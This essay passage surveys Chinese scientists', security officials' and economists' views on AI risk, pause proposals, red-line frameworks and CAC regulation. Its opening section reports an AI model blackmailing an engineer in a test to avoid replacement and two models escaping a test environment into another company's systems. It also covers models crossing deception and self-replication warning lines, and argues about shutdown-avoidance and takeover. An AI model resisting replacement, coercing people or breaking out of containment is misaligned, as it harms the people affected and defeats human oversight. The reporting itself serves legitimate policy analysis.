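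These scientists also argue that an AI system that plans well enough will find reasons to avoid being turned off, even if it has no fear of death, because it cannot reach its goal once it is off. It would seek more access and computing power for the same reason, since both would help it reach its goal. In a safety test that Anthropic published in 2025, its model Claude Opus 4 read that an engineer was about to replace it, and in many runs it tried to blackmail him. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave the model few other options, so the test shows that such behaviour can occur but provides little evidence of how often it would.

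A less artificial case came in July 2026, when two OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment during an internal evaluation and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Zhang Hongjiang, a visiting professor at the institute Zhang Ya-Qin founded, called this shocking at a forum that September. According to Lianhe Zaobao, he said that models can do damage without malice, simply to complete a task. The OpenAI models got around a restriction and were not resisting shutdown, but an off switch is also a restriction that a model could try to get around. In 2023 Yao and several other Chinese scientists had already asked for instant shutdown procedures in advanced systems, which only help if the system does not interfere with them.

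A system that nobody could switch off might still be harmless if it cared about people, but Zeng told the Security Council in 2023 that "we haven't given superintelligence any practical reasons why they should protect humankind", and that finding some might take decades. In a 2024 interview he compared the way a superintelligence would see people to the way people see ants. Builders rarely hate ants, but they pour concrete over nests because they want the site and the ants cannot stop them. On this view, a superintelligence could destroy humanity while using land, energy or materials for something else.

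An optimist could reply that AI learns from human writing and may pick up human kindness. At a Beijing forum on 25 July 2026, Zeng described AI as a mirror of society, with no values of its own, whose behaviour reflects the statistics of online text. His team had listed 176 patterns of bad human behaviour and found fewer than 30 of them in today's large models. China News Service reported his conclusion that many risks have yet to surface. The figures fit equally well with the view that most human vices don't carry over to machines, and a count from current models can't show which interpretation is right.

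Zeng's remedy is to give models a sense of self, the ability to take another's point of view, and empathy, so that they form their own moral judgments. This seems to conflict with his advice never to let AI decide anything. It is also risky, because a system that understands people's feelings can manipulate them more easily. Zhang Bo, who helped found AI research at Tsinghua in 1978, believes machines cannot be both intelligent and completely obedient, because they need some freedom to become intelligent. Logogram points out that he is chief scientist of a company that sells AI safeguards, which gives him a reason to stress the problem.

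The evidence is weaker for the later steps of this argument. Deception is well documented, and agents do get around restrictions, but the claim about superintelligence rests on reasoning about systems that nobody has built. Yao's "no question" is therefore too strong. But a government doesn't need certainty to act, and even a small chance of extinction would justify considerable sacrifice to avoid it. It is harder to decide which sacrifices to make, and what the scientists have signed is a better guide to that than their speeches.

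### What they signed

| Statement | What it asks for | Chinese signatories include |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | A six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4 | Zeng Yi, Huang Tiejun |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Global priority for reducing the risk of extinction from AI | Zhang Ya-Qin, Zeng Yi |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | Five red lines for AI systems | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue Lan |
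| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A prohibition until two conditions are met | Andrew Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin |

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* is the most famous of these and commits its signatories to the least. Its single sentence compares the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war and proposes no policy. Sam Altman and Dario Amodei also signed it, and both went on building frontier models. A signature therefore shows that someone takes the danger seriously, but not whether they would slow down.

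The pause letter asked for a halt, and Huang, the chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, has since moved away from that position. Asked in 2025 whether progress and safety conflict, he said that nobody should blunt a spear for fear that it is too sharp, and that the answer was to build stronger shields. Logogram notes that he never withdrew his support for the letter, and that his academy has produced little safety research, so others would have to develop most of the safeguards he calls for.

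The Beijing statement came out of the second of the International Dialogues. It names five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction;
- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm;
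- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

The last of these limits protects the rest, since nobody can enforce a limit on a system that hides what it can do. The signatories also wanted governments to register training runs above a certain level of computing power or capability. Enforcing a pause would require the same records, so Yao, Zhang and Xue have asked for part of what a pause would need, even if they haven't asked for the pause. The limit on self-improvement is the most awkward for the industry. It permits AI systems to build better ones as long as people approve and take part, but it doesn't say how much they must take part, so a researcher could satisfy the wording by clicking "approve" on changes he can't understand.

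The superintelligence statement goes furthest, calling for a ban. Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* gives two conditions for lifting it: broad scientific agreement that developers can build superintelligence safely and controllably, and strong public support. The Asia Business Daily's *From AI Scholars to Far-Right Figures* names both Yao and Zhang as signatories. They asked for a cap on capability, which might be permanent but would still allow work on less capable systems. That may be why a scientist who promotes AI agents could sign it. The drafters did not say who would measure public support, or whether Chinese opinion would count separately from American.

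The scientists' requests are more modest in more recent documents. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* describes the fifth of the Dialogues, where the scientists urged states to recognise a common threat from AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological misuse. These dangers come mainly from people who use AI as a weapon, and governments find them easier to discuss because they already have laws against such acts.

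Zeng, too, has put his name to proposals milder than a pause. With Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, he led the work on the World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance for the Well-being* (2025), which recommends a system centred on the United Nations, regular joint tests of frontier models, early warnings and shared testing tools. Staff from Alibaba, Tencent and other companies contributed, so the report is a poor guide to what Zeng himself wants. According to the report, governance is difficult because negotiations between many countries take years while AI changes by the month, and because some abilities appear suddenly once a model passes a certain size. The report uses aviation as one of its models, as Gong does, but concludes that AI's risks spread more widely and have less definite boundaries, so governments can't simply copy another industry's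 rules.

Of the Chinese scientists discussed here, Zeng and Huang have called for a pause, but only a short one. Yao and Zhang have called for a cap on superintelligence, and Xue for red lines and closer monitoring. All of these appeals were addressed to every country at once, so none of the signatories had to tell Beijing that Chinese laboratories should slow down alone.

### Yellow lines and red lines in Shanghai

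Red lines set in an open letter are not binding, and a laboratory that wants to respect one has to decide what would count as crossing it. The most detailed Chinese attempt to do so is the risk management framework for frontier models that Shanghai AI Laboratory published in July 2025 with Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety.

The laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, calls its guiding idea the "AI-45° Law". Under this law, a model's capability and safety should improve equally, following a 45-degree line when plotted against each other. If safety lags behind, the developer should put more work into it or hold capability back until safety catches up. Zhou complains that most of the field's effort goes into capability.

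An obvious weakness of the law is that capability and safety have no common unit. Nobody can say how much protection against deception equals a ten-point improvement on a programming test, and a developer could put almost any model on the line by choosing the scales. The law works better as a statement of priorities. Zhou acts on those priorities to some extent through the laboratory's safety research, but Logogram is unconvinced by part of that work because the laboratory presented its SafeWork-R1 model as safe by design but trained it in much the same way as other frontier models.

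The framework replaces the graph with two thresholds for each danger. A model crosses the yellow line, an early warning, when tests show signs of a worrying ability. The red line marks a level of risk the laboratory considers intolerable. To judge where a model stands, assessors look at where people will use it, who or what might cause harm, and which of its abilities would make that harm possible. The same knowledge of viruses is more dangerous in a model that anyone can download than in one that a few vetted biologists use under supervision.

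The response depends on the zone. Below the yellow line, a developer may release the model and monitor it as usual. Between the yellow and red lines, the developer must strengthen safeguards and control who gets access. Beyond the red line, the framework calls for suspending development, deployment or both. A state-backed Chinese laboratory has therefore described conditions under which work on an individual model should pause, though the pause would be voluntary and the developer would judge whether the conditions had been met.

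The laboratory tested leading models against its yellow and red lines in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, deception and self-replication. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed the yellow line for deception or self-replication. None reached the yellow line for cyberattacks or for conducting AI research outside human control.

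The two areas where every model was comfortably below the warning level in 2025 were among the main worries by 2026. At the 2026 World AI Conference, Concordia AI presented its monitoring of 47 frontier models from around the world. According to HK01, Concordia AI found that frontier models could discover software vulnerabilities on their own and might go on to attack them, and that AI had begun to improve itself recursively. It also found that AI-run research had cut some cycles of hypothesis, experiment and analysis from years to days, which leaves people much less time to review the results. Concordia AI used different measures from the 2025 tests, so the two sets of findings don't show which models have crossed which line. Hu Xia, an assistant to the laboratory's director, told the same conference that AI attacks were already happening and that developers quickly needed policies and tools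 for safe development.

### Who built CnAISDA, and when

The Shanghai laboratory is also a member of CnAISDA. Singer and colleagues attribute the association to a handful of well-connected people, above all Yao, Xue, Zeng and Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs who now leads a centre for security and strategy at Tsinghua. The British and American AI safety institutes, both announced in late 2023, gave them a model and an opportunity. Groups competed to own the new body, and at least one put up a website presenting itself as China's institute. Because the body became a network, the government did not have to choose among them.

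The association's members include Tsinghua, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Shanghai AI Laboratory and two research bodies under MIIT. One of these two, the China Center for Information Industry Development, does little work on AI and mainly supports industry associations. Singer and colleagues suggest that it may be there to argue for development among so many people who worry about safety. Tsinghua is clearly the centre of the association, since the association's address and telephone number are at the university.

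CnAISDA may represent China in talks with foreign institutes and advise the government. It has no known power to make a company submit a model for testing or stop a training run. Some of its members test models, but they do so independently. In mid-2025 the association appeared to have no staff or budget of its own, while Britain's institute had more than 100 full-time employees and about £50 million a year.

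Sources disagree about when the association began. Singer and colleagues date its launch to February 2025, during the Paris AI summit, and Guangming Online's report of an event there on 11 February names the association, under its Chinese name, as the host. MIRI says it was founded in June 2025. February must be right, because the association was already hosting an event that month. MIRI may have confused the founding date with the publication date of the study by Singer and colleagues, which it cites and which came out in June. The idea predates the launch, since Zeng showed a slide with almost the same name to an audience at the United Nations in September 2024.

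The association's English name puts "safety" before "development", while its Chinese name reverses the order. The document it handed out in Paris also differs slightly between the two languages. The English text proposes to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, whereas the Chinese text mentions only giving early warning of such systems. The difference matters because a government could later tie a halt to a threshold, but not to a general promise of warnings. Both versions call for the means to curb the spread and operation of dangerous models, but not their training.

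### A small group that the state relies on

A sceptic could still doubt that these scientists have much influence. They hold university chairs and advisory posts, and none of them can give orders to a company or ministry. Singer and colleagues, who are sympathetic to the group, describe its position as a minority one in policy circles that care mostly about development. They also think Beijing backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions. If so, the scientists are useful to the government as envoys even if no one at home listens to them.

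The group would answer that the state has few other people to ask. Xue chaired the MOST committee whose 2021 ethical norms call for AI to remain under human control, and Zeng sits on the national committee for AI governance. Yao, whom Xi has praised in a public letter, trains many of the people who go on to run Chinese AI companies and laboratories. If a ministry ever has to judge whether a model is deceiving its testers, it will probably turn to one of CnAISDA's members, because they are the ones in China with experience of such tests.

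The same people have most of the foreign contacts. Zeng and Zhang worked on the international scientific report on AI safety that Bengio leads. Xue and Zeng co-wrote *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) with Bengio and researchers from Oxford and Google DeepMind, although the paper states that not every author agrees with every recommendation. The signatories listed by *International Dialogues on AI Safety* include Mary Robinson, a former president of Ireland, as well as scientists. A pause would require Chinese and American experts to agree on what counts as deception or self-replication, and many of them already know each other.

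When Fu Ying introduced CnAISDA to English-speaking readers in February 2025, she disagreed with Bengio about models that anyone may download and modify. He thinks the most powerful of them could cause a catastrophe. She conceded that they are easier to misuse but argued that openness helps outsiders find faults. The dispute matters for a pause because China's leading laboratories have released many of their best models this way, and a developer cannot recall a model once thousands of people have copies.

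The contacts have produced at least one result inside China. In May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, leading developers promised to set risk thresholds that would trigger safety measures. Zhipu was the only Chinese company to sign at the time. An industry alliance under MIIT's guidance then wrote a Chinese version, which 17 companies signed, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent. The commitments are voluntary, and Zhang Hongjiang doubts that such promises can hold while countries and companies race each other. He told the September 2026 forum that nobody should count on self-restraint, and that governments need a way to coordinate across borders that puts safety ahead of competition.

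## The case for Party control and state security

Zhang Hongjiang wanted governments to put safety ahead of competition. Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, also wants the state to control AI more tightly, but largely because of that competition. In an essay published on 13 September 2026 in *China Cyberspace*, the CAC's magazine, Chen calls AI the main battleground of global technological competition and asks for a security barrier around it. The essay is the most detailed public statement so far from the security establishment, meaning the state security, internet-control and military bodies that judge AI by its effect on Party rule and national power.

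Chen's ministry, the MSS, oversees China's intelligence services and secret police (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). His essay opens with eight points that he attributes to Xi, which David Cowhig, a translator of Chinese official texts, has begun translating into English. One of them makes innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement". By citing Xi at such length, Chen is claiming to apply an agreed line, so the essay is poor evidence of dissent and better evidence of what the MSS wants the rest of the government to worry about.

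### Six risks, most of them foreign

Chen begins with political security. He writes that hostile forces and people with ulterior motives use deepfakes, generated articles and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply and in bulk. According to his figures, in a reprint of the list of risks on the Chinese financial site JRJ, more than 500 million people in China used AI products by June 2026, and daily use had passed 140 trillion tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process.

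His figures show how widely Chinese people use AI, but not how often anyone abuses it in this way, and he describes no cases. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gives a hypothetical example in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026), a Spanish version of a New York Times report. A fake video of Xi making an announcement might cause chaos before officials could deny it. Chen's wording covers much more than fake videos. "Harmful information" can be true, and "people with ulterior motives" can include Chinese citizens who criticise the Party.

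Chen is more concrete about cyberattacks, naming two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new phase in which AI carries out both attacks and defence. He says some countries and organisations can now automate the work of a skilled hacker, who finds flaws in software, writes code to exploit them, and links several into a path to the target, so an attack takes less skill and money. He does not accuse anyone of using either model against China. Martin adds that reports of software flaws have reached record levels since June, but that nobody has yet observed a matching rise in attacks.

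Chinese readers had a recent example in any case. Shortly before the essay appeared, a small team of programmers in California said it had used AI to build a self-spreading program, or "worm", that could take over millions of accounts on WeChat, China's most popular messaging app. Chen does not mention hacking by China. Days earlier, Anthropic had reported that a Chinese-speaking group, including two students at a university in Hunan, had used Claude to find several unknown flaws in a major security product.

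On espionage, Chen describes foreign agencies that use AI to collect data from the web, search it for patterns and build profiles of individuals. He also blames Chinese users who put sensitive material into foreign AI products. He criticises OpenClaw, an open-source agent, nicknamed "lobster" in China, that became a craze in early 2026. Such an agent needs permission to operate its user's computer, so anyone who takes over the agent can operate the computer too.

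Better evidence for this risk came from the American company Anthropic. According to Infobae, Anthropic disclosed in the week before the essay that the Chinese company Moonshot AI had passed its users' queries on to Anthropic's model, Claude. The queries included surveillance video linked to the Chinese military and private information from well-known Chinese technology companies. Anthropic competes with Moonshot and had reason to embarrass it. But if the account is accurate, people who thought they were using a Chinese service were sending secrets to an American company.

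The next risk Chen lists is the imbalance between countries. He accuses certain unnamed states, clearly the United States above all, of using national security as an excuse to blacklist companies, restrict exports, monopolise technical standards and keep their best models closed. The restrictions are documented, since Washington publishes its export controls. Unlike the other risks, this one harms China by slowing its AI progress, and a minister who considers that a security risk will not easily accept a treaty that requires it.

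Only Chen's passage on social governance is mainly about faults in AI itself. He mentions systems whose reasoning nobody can follow, deliberately corrupted training data, misuse of personal information, and automated decisions for which no one is clearly responsible. He says laws and ethical rules keep falling behind. American critics of AI make the same complaints.

The last risk is military. Chen argues that whoever uses algorithms to see, judge and strike more precisely will hold the initiative in battle. He cites the American and Israeli war with Iran, in which, he writes, AI combined intelligence from different sources, identified targets and helped commanders make decisions, and so moved from a supporting role to a key one.

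None of the six is loss of control. An AFP report in the New Indian Express, *China's spy chief warns 'hostile forces' using AI to threaten national security*, notes that Chen mentions neither existential risk nor slowing down. He nearly always describes AI as a tool whose danger depends on who uses it. Halter (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, likewise finds that the Party worries mostly about its own hold on politics. That fairly describes Chen's essay but is too narrow for the state as a whole, because a day later the CAC published a revised governance framework that treats loss of control as a core risk.

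### Tighter control and faster progress

Chen's first remedy is Party leadership. United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, quotes him as saying that the Party must manage the internet and data, and turn its leadership into effective AI governance. He then calls for closer coordination between agencies and a national platform to monitor AI risks and give early warning. He wants the government to issue regular guidance to companies and public bodies, and to pass laws that cover AI from research to use.

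In the same essay, Chen also calls for more AI development, and his proposals resemble those of Gao Wen and Gong Ke. Lianhe Zaobao reports that he wants more research on basic theory, computing chips and the software developers use to build models. He also wants shared pools of training data and faster work on the network that lets data centres in China's west, where energy is cheaper, process data from the crowded east.

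Chen's support for both control and progress is consistent with his premises. He assumes that AI is powerful enough to endanger the Party, that foreign rivals will keep building it whatever China does, and that a country which relies on other people's models is exposed to them. He therefore wants control to deal with people who might misuse AI inside China and progress to deal with enemies outside it, much as a government can restrict who may own explosives and still increase its own production of them. The combination may look contradictory to an American reader because the American argument is often between people who want more rules and people who want more speed.

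Xi used a gentler comparison in his Shanghai speech of July 2026, when he spoke of a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily. Two days later, a Xinhua commentary said that keeping AI trustworthy does not mean putting it in shackles. The law now combines the two aims as well. According to Huanqiu, the Chinese-language site of the Global Times, a single article of the revised Cybersecurity Law has since 1 January 2026 committed the state both to support AI research, training data and computing power and to strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. Zhang Linghan, a legal scholar, points out that another article now places all cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership.

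The reasoning would fail if AI were dangerous in itself. If Andrew Yao and Zeng Yi are right, a sufficiently capable Chinese model could harm China on its own, without any help from hostile forces, and faster progress at home would bring that danger closer. Chen's essay does not raise this possibility.

### What the CAC makes developers do

Developers encounter the control side of this programme mostly through the CAC. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file them with the agency. Each filing describes what the algorithm does and includes the company's own assessment of its risks. In August 2023 the CAC extended the system to generative AI. A company that wants to offer a chatbot to the public must first carry out a security assessment and register the model, normally through the CAC's provincial office, which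 can run its own tests.

A technical standard first issued by the committee TC260 in February 2024 shows what the assessment involves. The developer must sample each source of training data before using it, and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful. The developer then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk. The first risk listed is content that incites people to subvert state power or overthrow the socialist system. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse.

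A model must also refuse no more than 5% of the sensitive questions it ought to answer, such as ordinary ones about Chinese history or the political system. Without this rule, a developer could pass by building a model that refused to discuss politics at all. The authorities want chatbots that people will use and that give acceptable answers.

Supervision continues after registration. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign against abuses of AI. Mehr News, an Iranian agency, reports that in the first phase officials acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and took down nine open-source datasets. Unregistered models were among the targets. Xinhua's *China cracks down on AI misuse* (2026) reports that by early September the authorities had removed 5.61 million pieces of content and acted against 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. These figures probably cover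 a later phase, since Mehr News gives a higher total for content removed in the first phase.

Companies changed their products in response. ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu tightened their review of chatbot inputs and outputs. Zhipu, which makes the GLM models, uses other models to catch users who begin with harmless questions and shift their purpose over a long conversation. DeepSeek checks for anomalies while it gathers and prepares training data, to stop anyone from inserting corrupted samples. MiniMax got better at spotting requests for viruses and phishing software. Compliance work thus now covers protection against hackers as well as censorship, and some of it takes place before training starts.

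These controls do not limit how capable a model may become. A model that passes every test question about Tiananmen Square may still be very good at breaking into computers. The 2023 rules also exempt companies and research institutes that develop generative AI without offering it to the public in China, so a laboratory can train a model of any size and use it internally without registering. Compliance does take time and staff, which probably hurts small companies most.

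The system would still be useful to a government that wanted a pause. Developers are used to filing documents with the CAC, testing models to its specifications and withdrawing products on its orders. To police a halt, Beijing would have to remove the exemption for internal research and add thresholds for capability or computing power. These changes would greatly extend the rules, but they would be easier than building a new system.

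### Intelligentised warfare

The armed forces have even less reason than the MSS to favour slower progress. Chinese military writers describe modernisation in three stages: mechanisation, which gave the forces tanks, ships and aircraft; informatisation, which linked them through sensors and networks; and "intelligentisation" (智能化), which adds algorithms that interpret the data and help choose what to do. A 2019 defence white paper said that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon", and Xi called for faster development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities in his report to the 2022 Party congress. Chen's remarks on Iran suggest that this kind of war has arrived.

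These texts describe AI as something China must acquire before its rivals do, and contain no suggestion of a pause. China takes a more cautious position in its papers for diplomats. In one from December 2021, it asks countries not to seek absolute military advantage through AI and to keep weapons under human control. In November 2024, Xi and Joe Biden, then the American president, agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

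China also proposed a ban on some autonomous weapons in a 2022 paper for United Nations talks. The paper defined unacceptable weapons by five features, including that nobody can stop them once they start and that they can teach themselves abilities beyond what people expect. Weapons that teach themselves in this way resemble the systems Gao Wen would restrict, which exceed their design limits. But if a weapon must have all five features to fall under the ban, few armies would want one anyway, and the ban would restrict China little.

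All three commitments restrict the military use of AI but not research. Within that limit they are probably sincere, because the Party insists on absolute command of the military and a weapon that acts autonomously would violate that principle. Chinese scholars can also discuss military AI with Americans. The Tsinghua centre that Fu Ying leads has held 14 rounds of talks on AI and international security with the Brookings Institution since 2019, and a volume the centre published in June 2026 includes a chapter on competition and cooperation in military AI.

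A limit on frontier training might also have less effect on the military because some tasks, such as recognising a tank in a drone's video, do not need a frontier model. But combining intelligence from many sources and advising a commander may well benefit from one, and Chen lists both among AI's uses in the war with Iran. Generals would want to know whether the other side had a secret exemption for such work before they agreed to the limit.

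### Reasons to refuse a pause, and to want one

Any government that joined a pause would need to know that the others were keeping to it. Inspectors would ask where the large computing centres are, how many chips each one holds, who uses them and for what. A foreign intelligence service would ask the same questions, and some of those centres may serve the armed forces. The Ministry of State Security exists partly to keep such information from foreigners, so it could object to inspections even if it were convinced that a pause was wise.

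Henry Gao, a law professor at Singapore Management University, reads the essay as a warning of this kind. He told the New York Times that it drew a red line before American and Chinese officials met to discuss AI, and that Beijing would never trade data sovereignty or political security for an international safety agreement. His argument is persuasive about inspections. But "never" is Gao's word, not Chen's, and Chen's list of remedies ends with deeper international cooperation. An agreement that gave foreigners no access to Chinese data would not force the choice Gao describes.

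Chen's silence about a slowdown also shouldn't be read as a refusal. His essay came out a day after Dario Amodei's, and a minister's essay with eight points from Xi takes longer than a day to write and clear. A Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit found no sign that the timing was coordinated. Chen's comments on foreign monopoly are a better guide to how he would answer Amodei, who wanted the United States to stay ahead of China during a slowdown. By Chen's reasoning, a treaty on those terms would preserve foreign monopoly, one of the six risks.

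The hacking models, by contrast, give China a reason to seek international limits, because no Chinese agency has any authority over Claude Mythos or GPT-5.5-Cyber. The CAC can order a Chinese company to withdraw a product, but the MSS would need Washington's help to limit those models. A slowdown would also give Chinese engineers time to find and repair flaws in banks, power grids and apps such as WeChat before attackers had better tools. Kyle Chan thinks Chen's message is that China must use AI to make these repairs faster. That reading fits the essay closely, and it supports having strong Chinese models as much as weaker American ones.

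Analysts who spoke to AFP in September, in a report carried by Gulf News, saw more common ground than Gao did. Kevin Xu, founder of an American technology hedge fund, said that Chinese and American concerns about AI are more alike than different, and that the cybersecurity effects of agents acting without human oversight would rank very high among Beijing's. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua said that the two powers were developing a more realistic shared understanding of the risks, but that China was concerned "security" might become a tool to restrict its development. Sun's warning about the limits of cooperation is more credible because he has a stake in it, as he works at the centre that holds the talks with Brookings.

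Brian Tse, the head of Concordia AI, said Chinese officials rarely talk about stopping AI because they see it as like electricity or the car, hugely useful and manageable through regulation. He added that recent jumps in capability and a series of incidents had made AI risks a higher priority for them. Officials who see AI as manageable in this way will regulate how people use it long before they consider halting its development.

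The security services would gain more from limits on who can obtain a dangerous model than from limits on building one. They could keep the strongest hacking tools for the state and deny them to criminals, students and dissidents. China's open models make access difficult to restrict. Chen complains about America's "closed-source ecosystems", and China gains influence abroad by offering an open alternative. Yet an open Chinese model that could break into WeChat would worry his ministry at least as much as an American one.

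Accidents could also draw the MSS into the debate about loss of control. When two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, the victim was an American company and the source soon became clear. If they had broken into a Chinese power company's systems instead, the MSS would have had to decide quickly whether the intruder was an escaped model or the break-in was an American attack. Chen's essay would incline his officers to assume an attack. That risk gives the ministry a practical reason to want fewer escapes, and a quick way to ask Washington about the ones that happen, whatever it thinks of the predictions about extinction.

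## The case of the economic sceptics

Chen Yixin and the frontier-risk scientists disagree about where the danger lies, but both assume that AI will be very powerful. Economic sceptics are Chinese experts who doubt that it will pay for itself, or who fear its effect on jobs. In *PRC Elites Voice AI-Skepticism*, written for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, Daniel Fu (2025) gathered statements from sceptical academics, engineers, company heads and government advisers.

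Quotations can show that such doubts are respectable in China, but not how common they are. Fu calls scepticism about large language models the prevailing consensus, but the only poll of experts he cites dates from March 2023. He concedes in a note that this was before the first Chinese chatbot came out.

The sceptics complain that provinces waste money copying each other, that developers oversell their models, and that automation destroys jobs. The last two complaints are in tension, because a technology too weak to be useful would not put many people out of work.

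### Every province wants a computing centre

At the yearly meetings of China's legislature and political advisory body, Tan Tieniu, a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, warned provinces against rushing into AI together, predicting "overcapacity and a tangle of bad debts". Pan Helin, an economist on an expert committee under MIIT, blamed local governments for blindly supporting new industries with tax breaks and direct investment. Fu cites Guangxi, a southern region of little importance to Chinese AI, whose Party secretary said the region "cannot be absent" from the industry.

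Local officials have good career reasons to behave like this. The management professor Zhou Li'an is known for describing a "promotion tournament", in which officials compete for advancement by producing growth. Zhou now argues that the tournament rewards an official for bringing a local company into a new industry but not for clearing up debt, according to Sinification's *Economic Digest October 2026* (2026). A computing centre adds to growth during construction, and the loans may fall due after the official has moved on.

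Xi raised the same complaint in July 2025 at a conference on urban policy. He said new projects were always the same few things: AI, computing power and new-energy vehicles. He asked, "Should every province in the country be developing industries in these areas?" (translation from Bloomberg Law's *Xi Questions Local Officials on EV, AI Plans in Rare Rebuke*, 2025). People's Daily put the question on its front page.

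By the end of August the NDRC had turned it into policy. Zhang Kailin, an NDRC official, promised to curb disorderly competition in AI and said that each province should build on its existing strengths, according to the Egyptian news site El Balad. In October 2026 the Party and the cabinet issued harsher guidelines, in which they warned against "swarm-like" rushes into high technology and said that officials would answer for major losses caused by blind investment, according to Reuters' *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check*. A week later Xi repeated the warning in person at Ulanqab, a computing hub in Inner Mongolia.

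The best evidence that the sceptics were right comes from Study Times, a newspaper of the Central Party School. In November 2026 it reported that some centres owned by local government companies had bought mid- and low-end chips that could not keep up with large models. Across the country, customers occupied only 71.4% of data centre racks (the cabinets that hold servers). The Korea Times' *Why Xi's warning against a 'blind' tech rush is suddenly ringing louder* (2026) adds an explanation from the research firm SemiAnalysis that many older data centres are physically unsuitable for AI servers and expensive to convert. The empty racks therefore reflect wasteful spending on the wrong kind of computing rather than a surplus of AI computing, and advanced computing is still scarce.

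The commentary appeared the day after the authorities announced an investigation of Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, whom many regard as friendly to the technology industry. Shares in several Chinese chip companies then fell by around a fifth. But the authorities named no companies in the notice, and connecting the case with computing centres would be a guess.

Some officials and economists go further and argue that AI takes money from the rest of the economy. Xiao Yuanqi, a deputy head of China's financial regulator, said in November 2026 that AI investment worldwide was "overly concentrated" and was raising borrowing costs for traditional industries, according to Reuters' *AI investment is becoming overly concentrated, Chinese official says*. Two economists who spoke to Lianhe Zaobao, Xu Tianchen and Chen Bo, denied that this was happening in China, where they said the problem is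 too few projects with a decent return. If they are right, cancelling a computing centre would not by itself lead to more investment in other industries.

### Oversold models

Mei Hong, a former president of the China Computer Federation, complained that people promise too much on the basis of isolated successes with AI and ignore the conditions that made them possible. In April 2025 Zhu Songchun, who wants to reach AGI by a different route, called the field "exciting on the surface, but chaotic when it comes to substance". That same month Sun Weimin, chief engineer of the Cyberspace Administration of China, said that large models still had a long way to go before they could serve as tools of production.

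Sun's remark has become harder to defend. By June 2026 the labour economist Cai Fang was writing in Study Times that language models had reached roughly average human performance in many white-collar tasks (translated by Guo and Jia, 2026, in *Cai Fang's prescription for AI job disruption in China*). The hacking models that worried Chen Yixin and the AI-run research that Concordia AI described are tools of production by any ordinary standard. Mei's complaint holds up better because it concerns moving a model from a demonstration into a messy workplace. Zhu's is more difficult to judge because, although language models have improved far more than their critics expected, another approach might have done better with the same money.

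Capable models can still be a poor investment. Wu Xiaoying, an economist at Peking University, compares AI to the Solow paradox, named after the American economist Robert Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The Tencent Research Institute argues that much of the growth credited to AI has come from investment rather than higher productivity. Building a data centre adds to GDP even if no one ever uses it. However, American productivity growth sped up in the late 1990s, so the gains from computers may only have been delayed, and those from AI could be too.

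Di Dongsheng, a professor at Renmin University, expects the AI boom to reach a frenzy between 2026 and 2030 and then end in a crash. In *China's AI Strategy*, he compares it to the dot-com bubble, whose collapse wiped more than 70% off the Nasdaq index. He advises investors to move into gold, silver and cash. Yet he also wants the Chinese state to use subsidies and diplomatic pressure to spread Chinese AI around the world, at a loss if necessary. He sees no contradiction between these positions, and the dot-com crash supports his view, since the internet kept spreading even though investors lost fortunes.

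### Fewer workers, fewer customers

Cai Fang makes the most developed argument about jobs. In *How to View the Impact of AI on Employment?* (2024), Cai argues that AI differs from earlier machines because it could replace almost every occupation and is improving so quickly that workers have little time to adjust. He adds that large models are so expensive that their makers have to find paying customers, and the most obvious thing to sell is a way of employing fewer people.

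Optimists usually reply that new technology creates new jobs. Cai accepts that it has in the past, but points out that the people who get the new jobs are usually not the ones who lost the old ones, and may not belong to the same generation. In a 2025 paper on AI and employment, he added that the new jobs may be fewer than the lost ones and arrive later.

Huang Yiping of Peking University worries that layoffs during the transition to AI could lead to more layoffs. If a company replaces half its clerks, it saves their wages, but the clerks then spend less at other companies. Those companies lose sales and look for savings, and they can easily use AI to cut staff. Zhou Tianyong, formerly of the Central Party School, asks of the goods that machines will make, "who will buy them?" Sinification's *China's AI Jobs Problem*, a survey of Chinese economists, found that nearly all of them expect AI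 to hurt employment and incomes in the near term. China is more vulnerable than most countries to such a spiral because its consumers were already spending too little to keep factories busy.

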